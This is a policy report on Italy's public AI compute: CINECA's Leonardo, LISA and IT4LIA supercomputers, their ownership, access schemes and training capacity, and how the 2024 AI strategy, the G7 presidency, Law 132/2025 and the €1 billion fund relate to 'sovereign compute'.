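# CINECA, the Leonardo supercomputer and Italy's policy on sovereign AI compute

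## What does CINECA run, who pays for it, and what can it train?

CINECA is a non-profit consortium of Italian universities, research bodies and two ministries that runs the country's main public supercomputers. The largest, Leonardo, is in Bologna. Scientists use them to simulate weather, molecules and fusion plasmas. The same hardware can train artificial intelligence (AI) models, since both kinds of work require enormous numbers of simple calculations that graphics processing units (GPUs) carry out in parallel. Since 2024 Italian governments have presented this capacity as part of the country's technological sovereignty, in a national AI strategy, during Italy's G7 presidency and around the AI law of 2025. Whether that description fits depends first on what the machines are, who owns them and how much they can do.

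### The consortium and its European partner

Italian universities founded CINECA in 1969. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the European Union's joint undertaking for supercomputers, it now has 122 members: 71 universities, 49 other public institutions (research organisations, university hospitals, art and music academies, and a few agencies), and the ministries for universities and for schools. The CINECA presentation *The Italian HPC and AI infrastructure for Science and Innovation* (Bassini, 2025) puts the yearly budget at about €130 million and the staff at about 1,000. These figures cover both supercomputing and the digital platforms that CINECA builds for its members and for public administrations.

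A budget of that size cannot cover a machine like Leonardo. Bassini puts the 2020 Leonardo project at €290 million, which seems to include site work and a separate system for Italy's nuclear physics institute. EuroHPC JU runs the tender for such a machine, signs the contract with the supplier and pays part of the price from EU programmes. The host country pays the rest, in Italy's case mainly through the Ministry of University and Research. CINECA then houses and runs the machine as what EuroHPC calls the hosting entity.

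EuroHPC JU owns Leonardo, not CINECA or the Italian state, according to Cineca's *HPC Annual Report 2024/25* (HPC stands for high-performance computing). The joint undertaking and CINECA manage access together. Under EuroHPC's founding rules, the EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, which is roughly half for Leonardo. Researchers and firms from any participating country can compete for the EU's share, and Italy distributes the rest, so Italian teams can apply for both.

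Some of Italy's contribution to Leonardo also began as European funding, so the half-and-half split doesn't fully separate Italian from European money. Italy paid its part of two recent additions to the machine through ICSC, the national research centre for supercomputing (EuroHPC JU, *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA*, 2026). Italy set up ICSC under its post-pandemic recovery plan, which EU grants and loans finance.

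### Five meanings of "sovereign compute"

Officials at CINECA and EuroHPC routinely call this infrastructure sovereign. The word can mean at least five things, and a machine may be sovereign in one sense but not in another.

- Location: the country in which the machine stands. Leonardo and its successors are all in the DAMA technopole, a converted tobacco factory in Bologna.
- Law: the state whose courts and government can give the operator orders. This can differ from location, because a foreign company remains subject to its home country's law when it runs servers in Italy. CINECA is an Italian consortium and EuroHPC JU an EU body.
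- Operation: the people who administer the system and decide who may use it. In Bologna these are CINECA's staff, with EuroHPC JU sharing the decisions on access.
- Chips: the companies that design and make the processors, and the governments that can restrict their export. Leonardo's GPUs come from NVIDIA, an American company.
- Models: the developers who train the AI systems that run on the hardware and who hold the resulting parameters. A public machine in Bologna can run a model from Rome or one from California.

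In the annual report, the director of CINECA's HPC department calls staffing "inadequate" despite about 30 recent hires. The director also cites regional data showing that around half of the private sector's demand for technical graduates in Emilia-Romagna goes unmet.

### Leonardo, LISA and the IT4LIA machine

The French group Atos built Leonardo, which Italy's president inaugurated in November 2022. Its GPU section, the Booster, reached full production in summer 2023. The Booster has 3,456 nodes (individual computers on a fast shared network), each with four customised NVIDIA A100 GPUs, for a total of 13,824 GPUs. A smaller section of 1,536 nodes has only conventional Intel processors and is for programs that cannot use GPUs.

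Leonardo reaches 241.2 petaflop/s, or about 241 million billion operations a second, on the benchmark behind the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It ranked fourth in November 2022 and ninth in November 2024, then fell from tenth to twelfth in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Two machines belonging to the Italian energy company Eni ranked sixth and eighth on the June 2026 list, so Leonardo is Italy's fastest public supercomputer but not its fastest overall. The top ten did not change in November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026). 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reported a new Korean system in twelfth place, and Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reported the American machine Lux in fourteenth, which leaves Leonardo in thirteenth.

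The ranking is a poor guide to AI work, though, because the benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, the precision that physical simulation needs. AI training mostly needs only 16-bit numbers, which an A100 processes more than ten times faster. The director of CINECA's HPC department argues that NVIDIA hardware made Leonardo the European machine best placed to meet the demand that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a week after Leonardo's inauguration. In the director's view, Finland's LUMI, which is faster but uses AMD chips, suited AI users less well. But CINECA is judging its own machine, and developers have trained language models on LUMI as well.

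LISA, short for Leonardo Improved Supercomputing Architecture, is an extension of Leonardo for AI. EuroHPC lists 166 servers with eight GPUs each, 1,328 in all. Bassini counts 168 servers and identifies the GPUs as NVIDIA H100s, one generation newer than Leonardo's A100s. EuroHPC JU and Italy share the cost of €50 million, which covers the hardware, operation and support. The supplier is the French company Bull, which traded as Eviden when it signed the contract in May 2025. LISA was then due to be deployed before the end of the year, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA* (2025). It was inaugurated about half a year late, on 11 June 2026, and EuroHPC expected to admit users over the summer. The hardware was running by November, when LISA first appeared in the TOP500, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position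 in global rankings* (2026).

The third machine shares the name IT4LIA, "Italy for Artificial Intelligence", with the programme around it. The programme is one of 19 AI Factories, EU-backed centres that offer computing time and technical help to start-ups, smaller firms and researchers. CINECA coordinates it, with partners in Austria and Slovenia. The whole programme has a budget of €430 million, of which Bassini's slides list €300 million as capital spending. On 22 April 2026, EuroHPC JU signed a €290 million contract for the supercomputer's purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. EuroHPC covers half of the contract from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The Italian funders are the Ministry of University and Research and the National Cybersecurity Agency.

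The contract went to E4 Computer Engineering, an Italian firm from Emilia that will integrate the system, and Dell, the American company that will manufacture it. The main part uses NVIDIA's Grace processors, Blackwell GPUs and networking, with a data platform from VAST Data. A separate partition for inference (running models after they are trained) will have accelerators from the Dutch company Axelera AI and processors from the French company SiPearl. It is the only part of the three AI systems whose main computing chips are European designs. EuroHPC's announcement doesn't give the partition's size, and the large-scale training will run on NVIDIA hardware.

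The schedule for the IT4LIA supercomputer has also slipped. EuroHPC JU first said it would join Leonardo "from the beginning of 2026", and CINECA's annual report gave the same date. By September 2025, Bassini's timetable had moved production to November 2026. The tender opened that October, and the contract followed in April 2026. In June, EuroHPC JU described the system as "currently being deployed", which is the latest status found. Until it opens, the AI Factory is using existing machines, and it has offered start-ups and smaller firms computing time on Leonardo since April 2025.

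CINECA's other systems have narrower uses. Pitagora serves Europe's fusion researchers, Gaia provides cloud services, Marco Polo handles weather forecasting and astronomy data, and Megaride, in Naples, is a security system that the cybersecurity agency helped finance. Bassini's list of future projects ends with a €3–4 billion AI gigafactory, a far larger type of centre funded with public and private money.

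### Who gets time, and on what terms

EuroHPC JU and CINECA allocate time on Leonardo by application. Reviewers judge each research team's proposal, and successful teams receive a fixed number of hours to use within a set period. Italian researchers apply to ISCRA, the national scheme, which has several classes of project. The European calls have their own categories and award time in node-hours, each equal to four GPU-hours on the Booster. The table converts the quotas in Bassini's slides to a common unit, then shows how long each would last if the project used the entire Booster.

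| Type of access | Quota in GPU-hours | Equivalent on the whole Booster |
|---|---|---|
| ISCRA Class C (9 months) | up to 10,000 | 43 minutes |
| ISCRA Class B (12 months) | up to 250,000 | 18 hours |
| EuroHPC Benchmark (3 months) | 14,000 | 1 hour |
| EuroHPC Development (1 year) | 18,000 | 1.3 hours |
| EuroHPC AI and Data-Intensive (1 year) | 200,000 | 14 hours |
| EuroHPC Regular (1 year) | 208,000–882,000 | 15–64 hours |
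| EuroHPC Extreme Scale (1 year) | 980,000 or more | 3 days or more |

Researchers who pass peer review do not pay for their computing hours. EuroHPC JU also describes the AI Factories' support for start-ups and smaller firms as free. Larger companies, including Eni, the drug maker Dompé and the defence group Leonardo S.p.A. (unrelated to the supercomputer), deal with CINECA directly. Bassini's slides give quotas for the public calls but no prices for any user, so costs are hard to compare with those of commercial cloud services.

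The wait for computing time may matter as much to a start-up as the price. Bassini's plans for IT4LIA include trial projects that a firm can request on a simple form and start within two to five days, a fixed allocation for smaller firms, and about 30 proof-of-concept projects a year with expert help. The slides still listed these as future plans in September 2025.

CINECA counted 6,925 active users across its systems at the end of 2024, up 1,617 from a year earlier. About 70% worked at Italian institutions, followed by German users at 5% and Spanish users at 4%. AI and machine learning had become the largest field, rising from 7% of users in 2023 to 15%, just ahead of computational chemistry. Most users still worked in other fields, and any large training run has to compete with them for the same GPUs.

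### What the machines can train

As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a language model is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure calculates corrections to the model.

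Minerva 7B makes a good test case, because a group at Sapienza University in Rome trained it from scratch on Leonardo and released it in late 2024. It has about 7.4 billion parameters and saw about 2.5 trillion tokens, mostly Italian and English in similar amounts:

6 × (7.4 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations

NVIDIA rates a standard A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Leonardo's custom version is somewhat faster, so this figure is conservative. At that rate, the 13,824 GPUs have a combined peak of about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. No training run reaches the peak, because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported using around 40% of peak when training its largest Llama 3 model. At the same percentage, Leonardo would sustain about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Dividing the total operations needed for the training run by this rate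 gives about 64,000 seconds, or 18 hours.

The Sapienza group used only part of Leonardo, so its run took longer than it would have on the whole machine. The total was about 250,000 GPU-hours, which is also the ceiling for a single ISCRA Class B project. An ordinary national grant could therefore cover the final training run of a model of Minerva's size. Failed attempts and preliminary experiments would need additional GPU-hours.

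Frontier models take far more computing to train. Their developers rarely publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to estimate the total by other means. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 4,500 times as many as Minerva. Leonardo would need a little over nine years to perform that many, with every GPU working on nothing else. Grok 4 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may well have needed more.

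Many companies and public bodies use models of a size between these two. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as with Meta's Llama 3 70B, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table gives all three cases at 40% utilisation.

| Model | Leonardo Booster | LISA | IT4LIA machine (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 7B | 18 hours | 2.4 days | 4 hours |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 weeks | 20 weeks | 9 days |
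| Grok 4 | 9 years | 30 years | 2 years |

The last column is much less certain than the others because EuroHPC JU has published no GPU count for the new machine, only an expected peak of more than 160 exaflops (160 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for AI inference. If that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's most favourable measure, the machine would have about 8,000 Blackwell GPUs. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. This guess is consistent with EuroHPC's earlier statement that the Bologna site would have over 20,000 GPUs in all. On these numbers, the €290 million machine would have more than four times Leonardo's training capacity but would still take two years to train a model from 2025.

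The public machines are small compared with the world's stock of AI hardware. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that operators have installed computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s. Leonardo and LISA together equal about 5,700 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.04% of that total. The IT4LIA machine would raise the share to just under 0.2% if the world total did not grow in the meantime.

Leonardo does, however, have enough raw capacity to train the 70-billion-parameter model, which would take 14 million GPU-hours. CINECA's report lists about 882 million core-hours for the Booster in 2024. Each node has 32 cores and four GPUs, so this equals about 110 million GPU-hours. Training the model would use about an eighth of that supply, or fourteen times the minimum Extreme Scale grant. It would take six weeks if EuroHPC JU and CINECA turned away all other users.

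## What did Italy promise in its 2024–2026 AI strategy and its G7 presidency?

Italy's AI strategy for 2024–2026 proposed an AI Foundation, a national register of datasets and models, and Italian language models. It did not propose a supercomputer or mention CINECA or Leonardo. Italy's 2024 G7 presidency led to the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy launched with the United Nations. African start-ups now use Leonardo through the hub.

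### Who wrote the strategy, and what is in it

In July 2023 the interministerial committee for digital policy (CITD) decided to revise Italy's existing AI programme. Its chair is Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation in the prime minister's office. That October the prime minister's office appointed a committee of experts to write a new strategy, and the full text came out on 22 July 2024. The state's digital agency, AgID, provided the secretariat. Its *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) lists 14 committee members. Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria, coordinated the group. The other members included the theologian Paolo Benanti and Maria Chiara Carrozza, then president of the National Research Council.

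The committee's task was to support the government in drafting laws and policies, so its "promises" are closer to recommendations. Many of them begin with "Italy will have to" and name no ministry or deadline. AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* contains 27 actions, 24 of them in four areas:

- Research (six actions): keeping and attracting researchers, building Italian language models, and funding long-term projects.
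- Public administration (six): guidelines for buying and developing AI, staff training, and national projects to simplify services.
- Business (five): local "facilitators" to help smaller firms adopt AI, joint laboratories with universities, and support for start-ups.
- Training (seven): AI teaching in schools and all degree courses, more doctoral places, and retraining for workers.

The remaining three actions are meant to make the others possible. They are the register of datasets and models, the AI Foundation, and an upgrade of communication networks, which the experts expected AI traffic to congest. Only the register and the network upgrade are listed under infrastructure, and neither would add computing capacity.

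The experts write in general terms that Italy must keep investing in more efficient computing infrastructure that is increasingly dedicated to AI. Later they repeat the need for "physical" infrastructure, but add that collections of training data deserve even more attention. The only national university consortium for computing they name is CINI, which coordinates computer science research and is not CINECA.

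This gap is surprising, since Leonardo was then the seventh-fastest supercomputer in the world. The most likely explanation is that the university ministry and EuroHPC JU were already responsible for buying supercomputers. They later ordered LISA and the IT4LIA machine through the same channel. The OECD's 2025 report *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gave Leonardo its own section in its review of Italy's AI policy.

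The strategy has no budget either. The experts asked for a dedicated fund but did not give its size, and they chose to leave costs out of their monitoring system. They wrote that every action had a numerical target, but the published text does not list the targets. One of the few firm quantities is a request for at least 40 scholarships a year in each of five national doctorates. The OECD found that money for the strategy came through separate initiatives, many of which relied on the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. The experts warned that many AI researchers had temporary jobs paid for by that fund, and that Italy would probably lose these researchers when the money ran out.

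### The argument for building at home

The experts argue that Italy should not limit itself to using imported AI. In their view, generic foreign systems fit Italian firms and public offices poorly and could erode what makes the country's manufacturers distinctive. They also expect long-term reliance on such systems to create "strategic dependence" on products that may lack adequate guarantees. Finally, they say that most generative models come from abroad and reproduce ideas and values that may differ from Italian or European ones, so widespread use could make Italian culture more uniform and stereotyped.

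It is not obvious what Italy should build in response to the cultural concern, which is about models rather than computers. A model's answers depend on its training text and later tuning. The same model trained on the same data would give much the same answers whether its GPUs were in Bologna or Texas.

An Italian team might therefore need only to download a foreign model with openly available parameters and train it further on Italian text, at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. But the team usually could not inspect the original training data, and the experts want Italian models to be transparent about their data and to respect authors' rights. Those conditions favour training from scratch, or starting from one of the few models whose developers have published their data.

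The evidence for the worry about guarantees is weaker. The experts cite a 2023 Stanford assessment that compared ten model developers with the requirements of the draft EU AI Act. Germany's Aleph Alpha was among the three lowest scorers, so being European did not guarantee compliance. The highest scorer was BLOOM, an open model that an international group had trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. These results are better evidence for openness than for buying national products, although BLOOM is also an example of what researchers can do with a public machine.

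None of these arguments requires Italy to own the computers, because developers can rent the large amount of computing they need to train a model. Ownership matters more if a foreign provider might cut off access, or if the training data are too sensitive to put on its servers. The experts do not develop either point. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Supercomputing and AI*, a 2026 newspaper article, comes closer by arguing that training on national or European machines keeps control of data, algorithms and applications.

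Italy's 2024 strategy includes no action on chips, and public ownership of a supercomputer does not end the country's dependence on foreign ones. In *L'Italia nell'era dell'IA*, Floridi and Lovecchio (2026) rank reliance on foreign technology, above all hardware, as the most serious weakness of Italian AI, with a high probability and a "critical" impact. Their report comes from the foundation of the defence company Leonardo S.p.A., which has its own interest in domestic technology, but CINECA's reliance on foreign processors supports their finding.

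The experts' plan is more modest than their argument. They concede that Italy often cannot afford the investment needed for the largest general-purpose models. They propose Italian and multilingual models for particular fields, such as health and public administration, and recommend techniques for making models smaller. Public bodies could also choose products already on the market. Overall, the experts argue for building some models and many applications in Italy, with computing as a means to that end.

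The experts also warn Italy against adding further layers of rules to the EU's AI Act and advise it to help firms comply through guidelines instead. Yet the government had already sent parliament a national AI bill when the full strategy appeared. Butti said in an interview on the day the law took effect that much of the committee's work had gone into the bill (Astorri, *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*).

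### What became of the promises

The AI Foundation, a central part of the plan, was to be under the direct control of the prime minister's office. It was to manage the fund, maintain the register, oversee the facilitators for smaller firms and report each year on progress. In 2025, however, the OECD described the Department for Digital Transformation as responsible for carrying out and monitoring the strategy through AgID. Neither the OECD's review nor the government's 2026 decree on updating the strategy mentions the Foundation. It is easily confused with two existing bodies: FAIR, a research partnership with €114.5 million of recovery money, and AI4I, an institute for industrial AI in Turin. The experts treated both as separate organisations that the new Foundation would work with.

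The register has made little visible progress. The experts wanted every publicly funded project to list the datasets it used and the models it produced, so that other developers could reuse them. The OECD recorded only a register for transport applications, which was still "in development".

Italian language models are the most successful of the three, though it's hard to credit the strategy for that. Floridi and Lovecchio name six families: Minerva, Velvet, Italia, Colosseum, FastwebMIIA and Vitruvian. Only Minerva comes from a public institution, Sapienza University, and its first versions appeared three months before the full strategy. Companies developed the other five, but some still depended on public computing. Almawave trained Velvet on Leonardo, and iGenius (now Domyn) trained Italia there. The experts had instead proposed a competition in which projects would advance in stages and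 an ethics committee would supervise each one.

Leonardo also contributed to the development of Mistral 7B, a widely used model from a French company, according to the OECD. That fits EuroHPC's purpose, but it means that time on a computer in Bologna does not necessarily reduce Italy's reliance on foreign models.

*L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a paper in the Bank of Italy's series, calls for a coherent strategy that makes computing centres easy to use, encourages data sharing and gives firms legal certainty. It favours these measures over poorly targeted subsidies.

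### The missing successor

Italy had not announced an approved successor to its 2024–2026 AI strategy by early December 2026, the strategy's final month. The AI law of 2025 requires CITD to approve a national strategy at least every two years. CITD heard a report on the law at its meeting of 26 November 2025 but passed no resolution on a new strategy (CITD, 2025).

Work on the update began in 2026. A decree of 6 May from the prime minister's office set up a committee of 13 to prepare a strategy for 2026–2028 (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). Greco is again the coordinator, and four other members of the first group have returned. The ministries for enterprise, universities and defence each have a representative. No member represents CINECA, although the committee can hold hearings with outside organisations.

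The members took office on 18 June, the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Governo*. They are unpaid. They are also bound by confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell whether public computing will have a larger role this time. Their mandate runs until 31 January 2027 at the latest, a month after the old strategy expires. Butti can reactivate the committee after that.

CITD has moved faster on cloud services. In November, Salerno (2026) reported in *Strategia Cloud Italia 2027-2029* that CITD had approved a plan to connect central and local public infrastructure, prepare it for AI and reduce dependence on non-EU suppliers. The plan still has to go through the joint conference of central, regional and local governments before it takes effect in 2027.

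### What the G7 presidency produced

Italy held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, in 2024. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni made AI a main theme of the leaders' summit at Borgo Egnazia in June and invited Pope Francis to speak about it. In their communiqué, the leaders promised an action plan on AI at work and asked their labour ministers to write it. They wanted AI to raise productivity and create good jobs, and they committed to narrowing digital divides, including the one between men and women. The ministers adopted the plan in Cagliari that September. It covers retraining, workers' rights and consultation with employers and unions, but does not bind governments or companies.

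The presidency also continued the Hiroshima Process, started by Japan in 2023, which had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. To help check whether companies follow the code, the G7 under Italy's presidency worked with the OECD on a common questionnaire about how developers identify risks, secure their systems and inform the public. The OECD opened the reporting scheme in February 2025, and about 20 organisations published the first reports that spring. Taking part is voluntary, and the companies describe their own practices. In October 2024 the G7's digital ministers added a toolkit for governments that want to use AI in public services.

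These agreements concern the use and management of AI. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development is the part of the presidency's work that involves computing. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) describes it as a G7-endorsed project that Italy's enterprise ministry co-leads with the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The Hub is part of Italy's cooperation with Africa under the Mattei Plan and opened in Rome in June 2025.

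CINECA supplies the Hub with computing time. According to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*, the first group of 130 African start-ups had access to GPUs on Leonardo and to cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. CINECA also helped prepare a Hub report on what UNDP calls a $30 billion gap in Africa's investment in computing. In Bologna in June 2026, the Hub's participants signed seven partnerships with European companies. The agreements include plans to run African AI workloads on European supercomputers.

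The amounts are useful for small firms but modest for CINECA. *Bringing Africa's AI Innovators to Boulder*, an article from UNA Boulder, a local United Nations association, gives the Hub's own total as 1.5 million GPU-hours made available and more than $3 million in computing credits, but doesn't break the figures down by supplier. If all the GPU-hours came from Leonardo, they would occupy its whole Booster for four and a half days, about 1.2% of a year. Divided equally among the 130 start-ups, they would come to about 11,500 hours each, slightly more than the smallest class of Italian research grant.

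### What officials mean by sovereignty

The 2024 strategy refers to "strategic dependence", an idea that later official statements have applied to quite different things. In the interview of 10 October 2025, which the government republished on its website, Butti looked forward to a "national champion" in AI, created with help from the €1 billion fund. He did not use the word sovereignty, but his concern was who owns AI companies. That comes closest to the sense of sovereignty that depends on who develops the models, though a national champion could still train its models on rented American servers.

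By June 2026 Butti was saying that the government was working on a data agency "to guarantee sovereignty", according to Zazoom's *Tech sottosegretario Butti* (2026), an aggregator's copy of a newspaper item. The item also mentions the national hub that stores public administrations' data and efforts to improve its quality. Sovereignty here means control over records, which depends mainly on which law applies to the servers and who runs them. The cloud plan of November 2026 also concerns suppliers and the law they are subject to, but its boundary is the EU, so a French or German provider would satisfy it.

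At LISA's inauguration that June, EuroHPC JU's director, Anders Jensen, spoke of "our sovereign supercomputing ecosystem", Il Sole 24 Ore reported. He meant machines located in Europe under European management, not their chips, since LISA's GPUs come from NVIDIA.

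## What do the 2025 AI law and the €1 billion fund do for sovereign compute?

Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law, makes technological sovereignty an official aim but does not fund any computers. It lets public bodies favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy, and it authorises the state to invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI and related technologies. The law's text, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), does not mention CINECA or Leonardo, and none of its 28 articles deals with supercomputers.

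### Sovereignty without a budget

The law refers to technological sovereignty in Article 5(1)(a), which requires public authorities to promote the development and use of AI to raise productivity, help start new businesses and support Italy's many small firms. The wider purposes are to make the economy more competitive and to increase "the technological sovereignty of the Nation" within the European strategy.

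The law does not define technological sovereignty, and this goal can conflict with the goal of raising productivity. A manufacturer that adopts an American AI service may become more productive but also more dependent on a foreign supplier. Article 5 gives no guidance on which goal should come first.

Under Article 19, the prime minister's digital department prepares the national AI strategy in agreement with AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), which the law designates as Italy's AI authorities. It must also consult the ministers for enterprise, universities and defence. The strategy has to promote research, coordinate the public administration's work on AI and direct incentives for business. The article does not list computing capacity among these aims, but the next strategy could still cover it.

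The same article creates a committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister or a delegate, to coordinate publicly funded or supervised bodies that work on AI and digital innovation. The committee decides which bodies to include. CINECA receives public funding and has two ministries among its members, so it could be included. Inclusion would give the government a new way to influence CINECA's priorities, but the committee has no money of its own.

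Article 27 bars the law from creating new costs for the public finances, except for €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for the foreign ministry to try out AI in its services to citizens and firms. The total of €600,000 is about 0.2% of the contract for the IT4LIA supercomputer, and it comes from a reserve that the budget had already set aside for the ministry.

The restriction applies only to costs that arise from this law. Parliament can still fund supercomputers through the budget or other legislation.

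### The server-location clause

For a few months in 2025, the bill contained a much stronger provision on computing. The Senate added a new Article 6(2) requiring AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, with the stated purpose of protecting the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March. The Chamber of Deputies removed the clause and passed its own version on 25 June (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), and the Senate accepted the amended bill that September. Article 6(2) of the final law deals with other matters.

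The deleted clause is easy to confuse with Article 5(1)(d), which survived. Both favour Italian data centres, but they differ in scope and force.

| | Server-location clause (deleted) | Article 5(1)(d) (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI systems for public use, except in military operations abroad | Public purchases of AI systems and models |
| What should be in Italy | The servers running the system | The storage and processing of strategic data, including backup arrangements |
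| Legal force | Obligation | Optional preference |

The deleted clause would have required a town council's chatbot for questions about rubbish collection to run on a server in Italy, even if it handled no sensitive information. Article 5(1)(d) lets the council buy a service that runs in Ireland. If the system handled strategic data, the council could favour a supplier with Italian data centres but would not have to.

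Technology companies opposed the clause. Many AI services run only in their providers' own data centres, so public offices would have lost access to any service not offered from Italy. TIM, the former telephone monopoly, disagreed with its own trade association's position. It had a commercial interest in the outcome because it owned data centres in Italy and was the largest shareholder in the company running the national hub for public administrations' data.

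A requirement to keep data in Italy also raised legal doubts. The EU's AI Act is meant to let compliant AI systems circulate throughout the single market, and it restricts the extra conditions that member states can impose. A separate 2018 EU regulation banned national requirements to keep non-personal data within a country's borders, unless public security justified them and they were proportionate. Italy might have defended such a rule for police or defence data, but it would have had more difficulty justifying one for a rubbish-collection chatbot.

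An opinion published by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, raised two drafting problems. The clause did not make clear how far it applied to private companies that provide public services. It also imposed a general obligation to use Italian servers, while under Article 5(1)(d) authorities only had to "direct" purchasing platforms towards suppliers with data centres in Italy. The opinion suggested that parliament should settle how the two provisions fitted together. The lower house deleted the clause, which left only the weaker provision in Article 5(1)(d).

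Article 5(1)(d) became weaker during the bill's passage. An earlier version provided that solutions with Italian data centres "are" preferred, but in the final law they "may be" preferred. Buyers can therefore ignore the preference without breaking the law, whereas under the earlier wording a supplier that lost a contract could have argued that the buyer had ignored a required preference. Buyers who use the preference must still respect competition law and treat suppliers proportionately and without discrimination.

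The type of data covered by Article 5(1)(d) also changed, from "critical" in the Chamber's opinion to "strategic" in the final law, which doesn't define either term. In ACN's rules for public cloud services, strategic data are those whose compromise could harm national security, while critical data support important functions such as health care and public safety. If Article 5 follows that classification, a hospital's records would usually fall outside the preference.

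The opposition complained that even strategic data had lost protection, but the Democratic Party had wanted the clause removed. In a dossier, Deputati PD, the party's group in the Chamber, credits itself and the other opposition parties with the deletion. It describes the clause as a "generic" obligation that guaranteed neither transparency nor security. But it calls the result only a partial improvement, because the government did not replace the clause with stronger protection for data.

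That criticism is fair of Law 132/2025, which does not require any public body to keep its AI data in Italy. But strategic data still have some protection under ACN's cloud rules, which predate the AI law and apply stricter security requirements to more sensitive data.

The deleted clause would also have done less for sovereignty than its supporters implied. It regulated only the location of the servers, not their ownership, chips or models, so a foreign cloud company with data centres in Italy could have complied. The clause might have increased demand for such data centres, but not for CINECA, whose supercomputers mainly serve research and development projects rather than public offices' everyday services.

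### The decrees that should complete the law

The law leaves many details to legislative decrees, which the government writes under instructions from parliament. Article 16 calls for comprehensive rules on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. Article 24 calls for decrees that adapt Italian law to the EU's AI Act and deal with illegal uses of AI. The government had until 10 October 2026, 12 months after the law took effect, to issue the decrees.

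The cabinet approved drafts of the decrees on 10 June 2026, but only in a preliminary examination (Consiglio dei ministri, 2026). Parliamentary committees, the regions and the relevant authorities still had to give their opinions. On 3 July the government sent one of the drafts to parliament and asked the committees to begin at once, although the opinions of the regions, the data protection authority, ACN and AgID had not yet arrived. It is unclear whether the government adopted the final decrees before the October deadline.

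This draft, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), has 51 articles. Most set out the powers of the authorities, penalties, and AI training for schools, professions and public offices. The draft contains no plan to buy computing capacity, but it could give CINECA a role in Italy's regulatory sandbox, where developers can test AI systems under supervision. The university ministry would select existing research institutions as technical centres for the sandbox. According to the explanatory notes, university consortia are eligible, which includes CINECA, although the notes do not single it out.

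Progress on Article 16 is harder to judge. Garante Privacy, the data protection authority, reviewed two drafts in July, and its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) identifies Article 24 as the legal basis of both. But one article in the larger draft covers the subject of Article 16. It would extend trade secret protection to training data, algorithms and mathematical methods, including model architectures and training settings, if they meet the existing conditions for secrecy.

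This would cover only part of what parliament requested. Article 16 also calls for rules on when developers may use data and methods for training, what rights and duties they have, and how courts should deal with violations. Such rules could affect teams on Leonardo as much as the number of GPU-hours they receive does, since a team needs to know which texts it can lawfully use before it trains a model.

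Stronger trade secrecy would also fit poorly with other parts of Italy's policy. The 2024 strategy proposed a public register of datasets and models, and Article 5(1)(d) lets public buyers prefer models with transparent training methods. A company could still disclose its methods, but the draft would give it firmer legal grounds for keeping them secret.

### Is it one billion or two?

The government announced a €1 billion AI fund in March 2024, a year and a half before the law took effect. CDP Venture Capital, an arm of the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), was to manage it. In April 2024 the company split the fund into €580 million for start-ups, €300 million for more mature firms and €120 million for technology transfer (turning research into products and companies).

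Article 23 of the law authorises investments of up to €1 billion through the same company. This most likely gives the 2024 plan a legal basis rather than adding a second billion. The cabinet approved the original bill in April 2024, the same month as CDP Venture Capital's breakdown. Article 23's categories also closely match those in the breakdown: small and medium-sized innovative firms from their first experiments to expansion, larger firms that could become "national technological champions", and technology transfer centres.

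The main difference is that Article 23 also makes cybersecurity, quantum technologies and telecommunications, including 5G, eligible for the €1 billion. AI companies could therefore receive less than the 2024 announcement suggested.

The money comes from the Venture Capital Support Fund, which parliament created in the budget law for 2019. The enterprise ministry can use it to buy shares in one or more specialised funds that CDP Venture Capital manages. Other funds run by the company can invest alongside them. Article 23 can authorise €1 billion even though Article 27 forbids new spending, because the €1 billion comes from existing resources.

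The enterprise ministry, the prime minister's digital department and ACN have representatives on the funds' governing bodies, but the university ministry, which provides much of Italy's money for CINECA's machines, does not.

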